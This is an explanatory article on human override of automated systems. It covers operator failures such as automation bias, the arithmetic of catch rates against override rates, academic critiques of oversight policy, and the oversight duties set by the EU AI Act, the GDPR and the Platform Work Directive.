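# Human override of automated systems: what the law requires and whether operators intervene

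## What does it mean for a person to override an automated system?

A human override is a person's decision to reject, change or reverse what an automated system has recommended or done, or to stop the system altogether. Automated systems now score benefit claims, mark up medical scans, sort job applicants, steer cars, fly aircraft and trade shares, and many of the laws that allow this require that someone be able to step in. The operator is the person who watches or reviews the system and has the power to override it. Operators include a driver in a partly automated car, a caseworker reviewing a fraud score, and a software developer whose AI agent (a program that carries out a series of actions with software tools) asks permission before it deletes a file.

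Overriding an automated system is one part of human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as the deliberate human activity of monitoring a system and intervening when necessary, and treats oversight as effective if it makes harm rarer and milder. By that standard, a power to intervene achieves nothing if nobody uses it or if people use it on the wrong cases. A law can grant this power, but whether operators intervene correctly and in time is an empirical question.

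### The forms an override takes

The mildest form of override is rejecting a recommendation. Software that recommends or scores while a person formally decides is called decision support. An admissions officer overrides it by admitting an applicant despite a low score, before the score has affected the applicant. A person can also reverse a decision that has already taken effect, as when a caseworker restores a payment that a benefits system stopped. Even a correct reversal can leave harm behind, because the claimant may have gone weeks without money.

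Dismissing an alert is a different kind of override, because the person carries on with what they were already doing. For example, prescribing software warns a doctor that two drugs interact, and the doctor prescribes both anyway. A count of dismissed alerts does not show whether the doctor knew that the patient had taken both drugs together safely for years or had stopped reading the warnings.

In a car or a cockpit, overriding the system often means taking control. This is the most demanding kind of override because the operator has to start doing the system's job at once, in whatever situation the system has left. Stopping the system requires less knowledge. A worker who hits the stop button on a factory robot does not need to know the right movement, only that the current one is about to injure someone. But stopping works only where standing still is safe, so it is not an option for an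 aircraft in flight.

*Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) also counts it as an intervention when an operator who cannot fix a problem brings in someone who can, such as a developer able to adapt the system. The scope of an override therefore depends on who intervenes. In a hospital case discussed by Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects one patient's report, while a clinical lead who sees the same mistake recurring suspends the tool for a category of scans.

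### Approving each output, or watching a system that acts

Engineers often call a system "human in the loop" if it cannot act until an operator approves, and "human on the loop" if it acts on its own while an operator watches, ready to interrupt. The two arrangements differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. Cases wait if a caseworker who must approve every decision goes to lunch, but a car keeps driving if its safety driver looks at a phone.

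Approval therefore looks like the safer design, but an operator with a long queue can approve outputs with one click, without examining them. This is called rubber-stamping, and the file will still record a human decision in every case.

Human monitoring of an automated system fails when the person watching gets bored. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander, and concludes that this oversight would be ineffective. Gaube and colleagues also note that people are badly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring.

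A compromise is to send the operator only the doubtful cases, but this works only if the system can identify them, and sometimes it can't. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, on three sets of questions about detecting deception. The model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

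### What an effective override needs

Suppose a hospital uses software to look for bleeding in head scans, and the software misses a bleed. The radiologist can correct the error only if five conditions are met. She has to notice the problem, which means looking at the scan itself as well as the software's result. She has to recognize it as a bleed and not a flaw in the image. She needs enough time to act before the patient goes home. She needs the authority to change the finding and the willingness to use it. Finally, the control has to work, so that her correction reaches the doctors on the ward in place of the software's finding.

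An override succeeds only if all five conditions hold, so modest weaknesses compound. If each condition holds in 90% of the cases where the earlier ones held, the override succeeds in 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of cases. The 90% figure is invented, but the calculation shows why operators can have a working stop button and a clear legal power to intervene, yet still often fail to do so.

Three well-known problems interfere with noticing and judging. Automation complacency, which psychologists have studied in many experiments, is reduced checking of an automated system because it usually works. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output in place of one's own checking and judgement. Alert fatigue is the routine dismissal of warnings because most of them are unhelpful. Complacency and automation bias produce too few overrides, and alert fatigue produces too many. All three can affect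 operators who aren't lazy. Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system performs well, it is rational to attend to other tasks, and that people then become careless after a run of good results.

Sterz and colleagues have a shorter list of conditions, drawn up by a team from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science:

- Causal power: the operator can really change what the system does or what follows from it. A dead stop button gives only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores the operator's objections by default.
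- Epistemic access: the operator knows enough about the situation, the risk and the available remedies. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Self-control: the operator can decide on an action and carry it through. Exhaustion, drink or a job nobody could stay awake for can all remove it.
- Fitting intentions: the operator wants to reduce the risk.

The five-part chain mostly matches the four conditions. Noticing and judging fall under epistemic access, authority and a working control under causal power, and willingness under fitting intentions. Self-control has no corresponding link, but a radiologist who has lost it will usually fail at the noticing step.

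Fitting intentions also cover the deliberate misuse of an override, which the chain misses. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist overseeing a university admissions system who overwrites the output whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He has noticed the output, understood it, had time to act and found that the button works. The chain describes how a person corrects a wrong output, but he is using the same powers to overwrite correct ones.

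They argue that their first three conditions are together necessary and sufficient for moral responsibility for an outcome. If they are right, an operator who lacked the knowledge or the means to intervene was not morally responsible for failing to do so, even if the job description required it.

Gaube and colleagues build on this work and divide the problem differently. In their framework, successful monitoring depends on whether the relevant information is available and whether the operator detects it and interprets it correctly. Successful intervention depends on capability, which includes authority, skill and willingness, and on feasibility, which includes time, effort and cost.

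Sterz and colleagues' most useful addition is availability. An operator cannot notice a fault that the software never displays, and whoever built the display has to fix that. Feasibility includes the burden that acting places on the operator. Under the heading of accountability, they give the example of operators who must file a report after each override and who may let an output stand if they doubt they can justify overriding it.

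The accounts differ most in how they treat time. Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as weakening other conditions. A few seconds' warning is too short for an operator to understand the situation, and an option available for a split second hardly counts as one. Gaube and colleagues count time as part of feasibility, and also mention the delay between a warning sign and the failure that follows. There is a practical case for making time a separate link, because it can be measured with a clock and because more training or motivation does little to help an operator who has half a second.

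### Four outcomes, and why the override rate can mislead

An output is either right or wrong, and the operator either overrides it or accepts it, so there are four possible outcomes. Overriding a wrong output is a catch, and accepting one is a miss. Accepting a right output is correct, and overriding one is a needless override. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that operators override. The override rate is the share of all outputs that they override.

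Let e be the system's error rate, h the catch rate, and f the share of right outputs that operators override. The share of cases that end in error is then

e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

where e(1 − h) is the wrong outputs that nobody caught and (1 − e)f is the right outputs that operators spoiled.

Two hypothetical offices each handle 1,000 cases with the same software. In each office, the software gets 50 cases wrong and staff override 40 of its outputs.

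| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 40 | 2 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 10 | 48 |
| Right outputs overridden | 0 | 38 |
| Right outputs accepted | 950 | 912 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 4% |
| Errors at the end | 10 | 86 |

Without staff, the software would have made 50 errors. Office A's overrides remove 40 of them. Office B's overrides add 36, the same result that overriding 40 cases at random would produce on average, since 2 of those outputs would be wrong and 38 right. An inspector who saw only the override rate would think the two offices identical.

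Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, make the same point by looking at how often people follow advice. If a system is right in 66.7% of cases and people follow it in 66.7% of cases, their final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they reject.

Overrides reduce the number of errors only if operators override more wrong outputs than right ones, which in the formula means that eh is larger than (1 − e)f. This condition is hard to meet when the system is accurate, because right outputs are so much more common. Suppose the operators in Office C are suspicious of the software. They catch 45 of the 50 wrong outputs, more than Office A, but also override 10% of the 950 right ones. The office ends up with 5 misses and 95 needless overrides, for a total of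 100 errors, twice as many as the software would have made alone.

Telling operators to be more sceptical may not help. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, borrow a distinction from signal detection theory, a psychological theory of how people pick out a signal from noise. They distinguish sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs, from response bias, which is how readily the person reports an error on given evidence. An operator who simply becomes readier to object will catch more errors but also make more needless overrides. Greater sensitivity allows an operator to catch more errors without making more needless overrides.

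The formula assumes that overriding a wrong output corrects it, and that overriding a right one makes it wrong. Both are always true for a yes-or-no decision, but when there are more than two possible answers, a person can replace one wrong answer with another.

Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens. They chose hard questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence and showed lay participants the model's two most likely answers. On the 76 questions the model got wrong, participants adopted its suggestion 61.0% of the time. When they rejected it, they were right only 28.9% of the time. If Office A's staff had corrected their catches at that rate, they would have finished with about 38 errors instead of 10. Trained staff on familiar cases should do better, but the assumption that they correct every error they catch needs checking wherever the answer is more than a yes or a no. The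 assumption also fails when the override is a stop, because halting a system prevents harm without completing the task.

The formula also counts all errors equally, so a missed brain bleed adds as much to the total as an unnecessary second look at a healthy scan. A hospital could reasonably accept many unnecessary second looks to avoid one missed bleed.

Researchers use several names for these quantities. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends judging people's responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately, which amounts to reporting h and f as well as overall accuracy.

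Definitions that sound alike can count different cases. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) had people answer first and then see the AI's answer, and it measured reliance only where the two disagreed. This restriction makes sense because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, nobody can tell whether a person relied on the machine when the two already agreed. But it leaves out the cases where both made the same mistake, and people seldom override an answer they reached themselves. The share of machine errors that people catch will therefore usually be higher when measured this way than it would be in an office using the system.

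Outside the laboratory, the catch rate is much harder to measure than the override rate. Any computer system can log overrides, but counting catches requires knowing which outputs were wrong. Staff in a benefits office or a hospital may learn this only months later, through an appeal or a second scan, or never. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes tests of oversight that range from simple checklists to costly experiments, and the difficulty of counting catches is one reason for that range.

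## Why do lawmakers require a human who can override?

Lawmakers have several reasons for requiring a person who can override an automated system, and an arrangement that serves one may be useless for another. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles for such a person. The person may correct errors, take over when the system breaks down, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the people it affects, or carry responsibility for it. The other four roles have less to do with the quality of decisions: slowing the system down, preserving a job, helping users deal with the software, or simply showing that somebody did something about the risks. Crootof, Kaminski and Price complain that policymakers rarely state which role they have in mind, which makes it impossible to tell whether adding the person worked.

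### Arguments that depend on catching errors

The most familiar argument is that software makes mistakes and people can correct them. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a fraud-detection system called MIDAS with nobody checking its findings. It flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unchecked and, if no answer came, began taking money from people's wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues recount that a later audit found an error rate of 93%. When a human reviewer took part, 44% of the fraud findings were wrong. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud determination. The gap is large, but the reviewed cases may have differed from the others, and a 44% error rate is too high for a reviewer to be the only safeguard.

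People may also handle cases that the designers did not foresee. Software that estimates the risk of a treatment might assume that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that her patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can correct the estimate. This argument is stronger than a general appeal to human judgement because the doctor has a fact that the software lacks, although she still has to realize that the software left it out.

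Lawmakers sometimes hope that people will correct bias too. Facial recognition has made more errors on Black women than on White men, and this may be why Colorado and EU lawmakers wanted a person to verify its matches. This check helps only if the person is less biased than the software.

A law can make someone answer for a decision whether or not that person ever catches an error. But Crootof and colleagues, much like Sterz and colleagues, regard this responsibility as legitimate only if the person had the power, information, judgement and time to decide. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds that failures in human-in-the-loop arrangements are often outside the operator's control. Lawmakers could instead hold the head of the agency responsible, which would not require an override.

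### Arguments that hold even if operators rarely catch errors

Some European lawyers argue that letting software make an important decision about someone treats that person as an object, a mere collection of data. In the strong form of this argument, a human decision is more respectful simply because a human made it, regardless of how often the operator catches errors. But claimants may not feel very respected if an official approves their files without reading them.

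A weaker form of the argument, which is easier to defend, is that people should be able to tell their side of the story to someone who can change the result. The reviewer has to listen but does not have to find the errors unaided, because the person affected can point them out.

A person may also be there to explain the decision. According to Crootof and colleagues, someone in this role needs to understand the software's decision but does not need the power to change it. They cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate as AI involvement increased, although the source of the data mattered far more. An official who does not understand the output can still make up a plausible explanation, which may make the decision seem more legitimate than it is.

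Requiring a human can be useful simply because it slows a system down. If regulators required a person to approve every high-frequency trade, trading would slow down even if the person approved everything. The requirement can also protect jobs, whether or not the human improves accuracy, but Crootof and colleagues warn that professionals often present job protection as error correction. Keeping doctors in charge of a diagnostic system would leave patients worse off if the doctors made its results worse.

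Finally, human involvement can make automation acceptable to people who would otherwise reject it. If operators catch almost no errors, that acceptance depends on a false belief about safety, which is a weak justification for a law.

### Why a stop is easier to justify than a correction

Engineers have long provided for human override with the emergency stop. Under ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), an international design standard, a single human action must trigger the stop. The stop must work at all times and take priority over every other function. The machine must then stay stopped until a person resets it, and the reset must not start it again. Designers must also ensure that nobody has to weigh the consequences before pressing the button.

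That last rule makes sense because a needless stop usually does little harm. Suppose an injury is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. Pressing the button is then worthwhile whenever the chance of preventing an injury is above 1 in 1,000, even if nearly all stops turn out to be unnecessary.

Suppose a benefits decision is yes-or-no, and wrongly paying is as bad as wrongly refusing. At the 5% error rate of the offices compared earlier, 19 outputs are right for every wrong one, so a caseworker should override only on evidence more than 19 times as likely to appear when the output is wrong as when it is right. A vague suspicion is enough to justify stopping a saw, but not changing a benefits decision. The caseworker also has no safe state to fall back on, because suspending the claim may leave someone without rent money.

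On trains, a vigilance device guards against a driver who does nothing. The driver has to respond at intervals, typically by pressing a pedal or button, and the brakes come on automatically if the driver doesn't respond to a warning. This works because a stopped train is usually safe. The device confirms only that the driver can respond, and a driver may do that without having looked at the signals.

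ISO also bars designers from using the emergency stop as a substitute for guards and other safety measures. ISO (1996) already contained this rule and described the stop as a backup. A manufacturer cannot, for example, leave a blade exposed because an emergency stop is within reach. Lawmakers permit something similar when they allow an unreliable algorithm because a caseworker may overrule it.

Stopping a system does not always require a person. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. She argued that engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. People are left to handle the situations in which stopping is dangerous or expensive.

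### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much of the operators' work as they can. This leaves operators with the difficult tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate.

Automation also deprives operators of the practice they need for difficult work. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots back and forth. After years of watching a computer do the job, an experienced operator may lose this skill. Yet operators take over only when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge feared that the operators of her day were relying on skills from years of manual control that their successors would never acquire.

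A skilled operator still needs to know what the process is doing now. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the plant. An operator who has to immediately take over from a computer has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

Between emergencies, the operator's job is to monitor the system. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

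Finally, Bainbridge argues that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. She calls this an impossible task. If the operator's judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree.

This part of the argument is weaker than it seems. A doctor whose judgement is worse than the software's overall can still know that her patient refuses transfusions. A caseworker who must open every file is not waiting for a rare fault, although he can lose his skills in the same way as someone who is. Bainbridge's paper draws on studies of industrial operators, so separate evidence is needed to know whether its conclusions apply to a benefits office.

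She did not want to remove the operators, and she expected people to remain involved, partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or training them on simulators where that was impractical. The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to intervene in the real plant.

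### Green's survey and his alternative

Four decades later, governments were writing human oversight into policy with little evidence that people could provide it, according to Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He collected 41 documents from around the world. They comprised 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about risk-scoring tools used in American criminal justice and child welfare. He found them through searches, academic papers, news stories and the publications of vendors and agencies, so his counts describe this collection and not the world's laws as a whole. He sorted the documents by their central demand:

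- 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, often by giving people a right to human intervention afterwards.
- 14 emphasize human discretion, including the freedom to override a score.
- 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green first objects that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp the outputs. Where officials have real discretion, most of the studies he reviews find them poor at telling good outputs from bad ones. Policies that call for meaningful involvement do not define it precisely, and some remedies they suggest can backfire. In several experiments, explanations of an algorithm's output led people to trust wrong recommendations more. Green does report an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an evaluation found that child-welfare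 staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors. His evidence therefore supports the claim that oversight is unreliable better than the claim that it is impossible.

Green's second objection is that oversight requirements make bad algorithms easier to adopt. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, since a score that cannot change any sentence has no purpose. A court can, without contradiction, let a score inform a sentence but not determine it. But if the court doubted the score's accuracy, requiring judges to use discretion did not make the score more accurate.

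Agencies can also change how they describe an algorithm's role to suit the situation. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then called it a mere second opinion when the public objected. If something goes wrong, leaders can blame the operator. Correcting every error still would not fully answer this objection, because some uses of an algorithm are unjust however accurate it is. Green's examples include facial recognition and predictive policing.

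In place of a blanket oversight rule, he proposes that agencies justify each algorithm before using it in high-stakes decisions. An agency would have to show that:

- the use is not one that should be banned outright;
- the decision does not depend too heavily on individual discretion;
- tests have found the algorithm accurate and fair enough for the stakes.

If the agency planned to rely on human overseers, it would also need experiments showing that they could do the job, ideally first with laypeople and then with the staff who would use the tool. None of the existing policies required such experiments. The agency would then publish its case and wait for approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. Green's proposal is modeled partly on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

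Green's scheme sets an uneven burden of proof. When evidence for a combined human and algorithmic process is missing, humans decide by default, and the agency does not have to show that they decide well. Yet he cites research in which algorithms predicted more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. Rejecting a tool can leave people with worse decisions, although he points out that an agency could pursue other reforms instead.

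### Whether weak oversight is a reason to improve it

Crootof and colleagues agree that human oversight often fails, but they want lawmakers to design it better. They warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they find something that software does badly, add a person who does it well, and expect the combination to have the strengths of both. More authority would not have helped the operators who mistakenly uncovered the reactor core in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An instrument had shown an open valve as closed, and no instrument showed whether water covered the core.

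Crootof and colleagues therefore want regulators to cover displays, training and working conditions as well as the person. Their most detailed example is the US rules for systems that automatically stop a train to prevent an accident. Designers must keep the driver actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, give adequate warning before the driver has to act, and provide timely feedback on what the automation is doing and why. Related rules call for companies to record their assumptions about human performance so they can later compare them with experience. These requirements directly address several of Bainbridge's complaints, but they are expensive, and Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that regulation this heavy may be harder to justify where failures do not injure or kill.

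Green accepts that better design could help. In some experiments, results improved when people made a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. But training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's idea, arguing that training, procedures and design can add to the problem they were meant to solve.

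Green would keep an algorithm out of use until the agency knows whether its overseers are effective, while Crootof and colleagues take no general position for or against delegating decisions to software. Green's rule is better when lawmakers justify an override by the errors it will catch, since an agency can test that claim before anyone's benefits depend on it. The rule fits less well when the purpose is a fair hearing. In that case, a regulator would need to check whether people could put their case to someone with the power to change the result.

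## What does European law require?

The European Union has three main laws on human override. The AI Act of 2024 requires companies to build certain AI systems so that people can override them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts important decisions that a computer makes alone. The Platform Work Directive, also from 2024, gives couriers, drivers and others who work through apps the right to have the app's decisions about them reviewed.

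The AI Act's oversight rules apply only to high-risk systems. These include safety components of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, and systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit, education, policing and migration. The European Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). The Act divides duties between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a hospital buys software to detect bleeding in head scans, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

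### What providers must build

Article 14 sets out the provider's duties, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording as amended in July 2026. Providers must design a high-risk system, including its screens and controls, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Article 14 mentions in particular the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight therefore adds to those requirements, much as ISO treats an emergency stop as a backup to guards.

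Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the product where that is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a provider of radiology software could make it hide its result until the radiologist has entered her own, or tell hospitals to have a second doctor read a sample of scans.

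Article 14 then lists five things that the people overseeing the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
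- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The list covers most of the conditions for an effective override, but it doesn't mention the time a person needs to use one. A provider could supply a clear display and a working override button to a hospital that gives its radiologists only 20 seconds per scan. The stop button also depends on the system having a safe state to stop in, which a benefits system may not have.

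Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each checker wrongly confirmed 30% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 9% of them. The real figure would probably be higher, because false matches tend to involve people who look alike, so both checkers will often make the same mistake. The second check also means that more true matches are rejected. If each checker confirms 90% of true matches, again independently, both will confirm only 81%.

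EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A wrong match in those areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so lawmakers can remove the second check where it may matter most. Police who search recorded material for a match must still not base a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on the system's output. This safeguard is weaker, since one officer's confirmation might satisfy it.

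### What deployers must add

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Deployers must also monitor the system, and if they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

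Otherwise, deployers may organize their own staff and resources. The Act requires that people be enabled to override the system, but it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch, no minimum time for a review and no maximum caseload. By contrast, UN rules for automated driving specify in seconds how long a driver has to take over. The staff of Office B, whose overrides added errors in the earlier comparison, might all have had training, authority and a working override button. A regulator who objected would have to argue that this oversight was not "effective", or that the staff lacked the "necessary" competence or support.

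Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, criticizes both laws for neglecting the quality of oversight. Lawmakers could have required each deployer to measure the share of system errors its human reviewers catch, without setting a figure for everyone. Leaving out fixed numbers is reasonably defensible, since a caseload that suits a recruiter would be absurd for a radiologist.

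### The duty to make people aware of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14, which mentions automation bias, is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Commission's draft of April 2021 already included the reference, and they found little in the legislative history to explain why no other bias is mentioned. Psychologists have also documented the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people trust an algorithm less than a person even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate.

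Laux and Ruschemeier object mainly to how the Act assigns the duty. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs among the deployer's staff. The provider controls the display and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions, which also affect how readily people accept a wrong output. Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that deployers must also address the causes they control. This reading is plausible, but the Act does not state it, and a deployer could dispute it.

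A provider might also try to comply by adding a warning to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier consider this insufficient because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour does not achieve it. However, a provider worried about a fine could design its software to display so many caveats that staff reject correct outputs, and the deployer and the people it makes decisions about would suffer the consequences. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk because they preferred human mistakes to letting machines take over decisions.

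Proving a violation would be difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrong approval rarely shows that automation bias caused it. The official may have examined the file carefully and still made a mistake. A court could order an experiment that recreated the working conditions, but Laux and Ruschemeier think this would probably cost too much. They expect courts to rely on experts who examine the information staff received and the time stamps on their decisions. A log showing 200 approvals at four seconds each would be strong evidence of automation bias. However, Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs for only six months, unless the system's purpose or another law calls for longer, and a dispute over a benefit or a job can easily take longer than that to reach court.

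Sometimes there is no agreed right answer to compare the decision with, so nobody can say whether accepting the system's output was a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from Langer and colleagues in which ten women and ten men apply for a job, and the software selects three women and four men for interview. The provider's fairness test requires every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the software fails the test. The employer might still consider the result fair, since selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law wouldn't settle the matter with the provider's formula, because courts rely more on context than on a fixed statistical threshold.

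Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. Ideally, this would mean testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias, much as Green proposes for government algorithms. They doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would impose such an expensive requirement on every high-risk system, so they suggest a checklist verified by psychologists instead. A checklist would be cheaper but would not show how many errors a particular office catches.

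### When the AI Act's oversight rules apply

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The rules for areas such as employment, credit and policing were due to start on 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review notes, but a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are unfinished.

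If a system was already on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only if someone significantly changes its design afterwards. An employer could therefore keep using a recruitment tool from 2027 for years without Article 14 ever applying to it. Systems meant for public authorities do not get the same open-ended exemption.

Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it can presume that it meets the corresponding requirement of the AI Act. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the first standard cited under the Act covers quality management. The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a listing by Germany's standards body, dates the draft to September 2026 and describes it as mainly for organizations that put AI systems on the market or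 into service. The draft is not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set a caseload for benefits offices. It may also do little about the causes of automation bias that lie with deployers. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

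The Commission is also preparing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. They were still a draft in mid-November 2026, when Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) summarized their approach to employment. Under the draft, classification depends on how much the system actually influences a decision, so an employer cannot necessarily avoid the high-risk category by having a manager formally make the decision.

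The Act exempts some systems in sensitive areas if the provider judges that they pose no significant risk. No regulator checks this judgement beforehand, and Article 14 does not apply to exempt systems. One exemption covers software that checks a completed human assessment and is not meant to replace or influence it without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may defer to such software even when it is only supposed to support them. However, systems in these areas that profile individuals always count as high-risk and cannot be exempted.

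### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, whether or not the software counts as AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of an online loan application is a typical example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.

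An organization that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. This is close to the fair hearing described earlier. Because people have to ask for an override, the right helps only those who know about it and have the energy to use it.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and that word is its weak point. Laux and Ruschemeier write that it remains unclear how much human involvement takes a decision outside the article, and that outsiders can hardly ever prove whether a person really made the decision. This leaves room for people to rubber-stamp automated decisions, as Green warned.

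In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks (case C-634/21). The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Otherwise an applicant might be unable to hold either company responsible. The bank could say that an employee had made the decision, and SCHUFA could say that it had only supplied a score, although only SCHUFA knew how it was calculated.

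On Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, a decision can count as automated under the GDPR even if the bank employee has real power to depart from the score. They conclude that an organization could meet the AI Act's requirements on automation bias and staffing and still be making such decisions. Whether staff have the power to override and how they use it would then both matter. A bank's override rate would be useful but inconclusive evidence, since a low rate may only mean that the score is usually right.

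Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting organizations use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. Arthur Cox reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, has agreed on its position on the wider package of data-protection changes. The package is not yet law, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

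### Overseers with protection from dismissal

The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) has the most explicit rules on who may override automated decisions. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee these decisions effectively, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override them. Platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalize staff for doing this work. An employee with the authority to reverse a decision may still not use it if she could lose her job for doing so, a problem the AI Act's staffing rule largely leaves unaddressed. The requirement for enough staff is also closer to a caseload limit than anything in the AI Act, although the directive does not specify a number.

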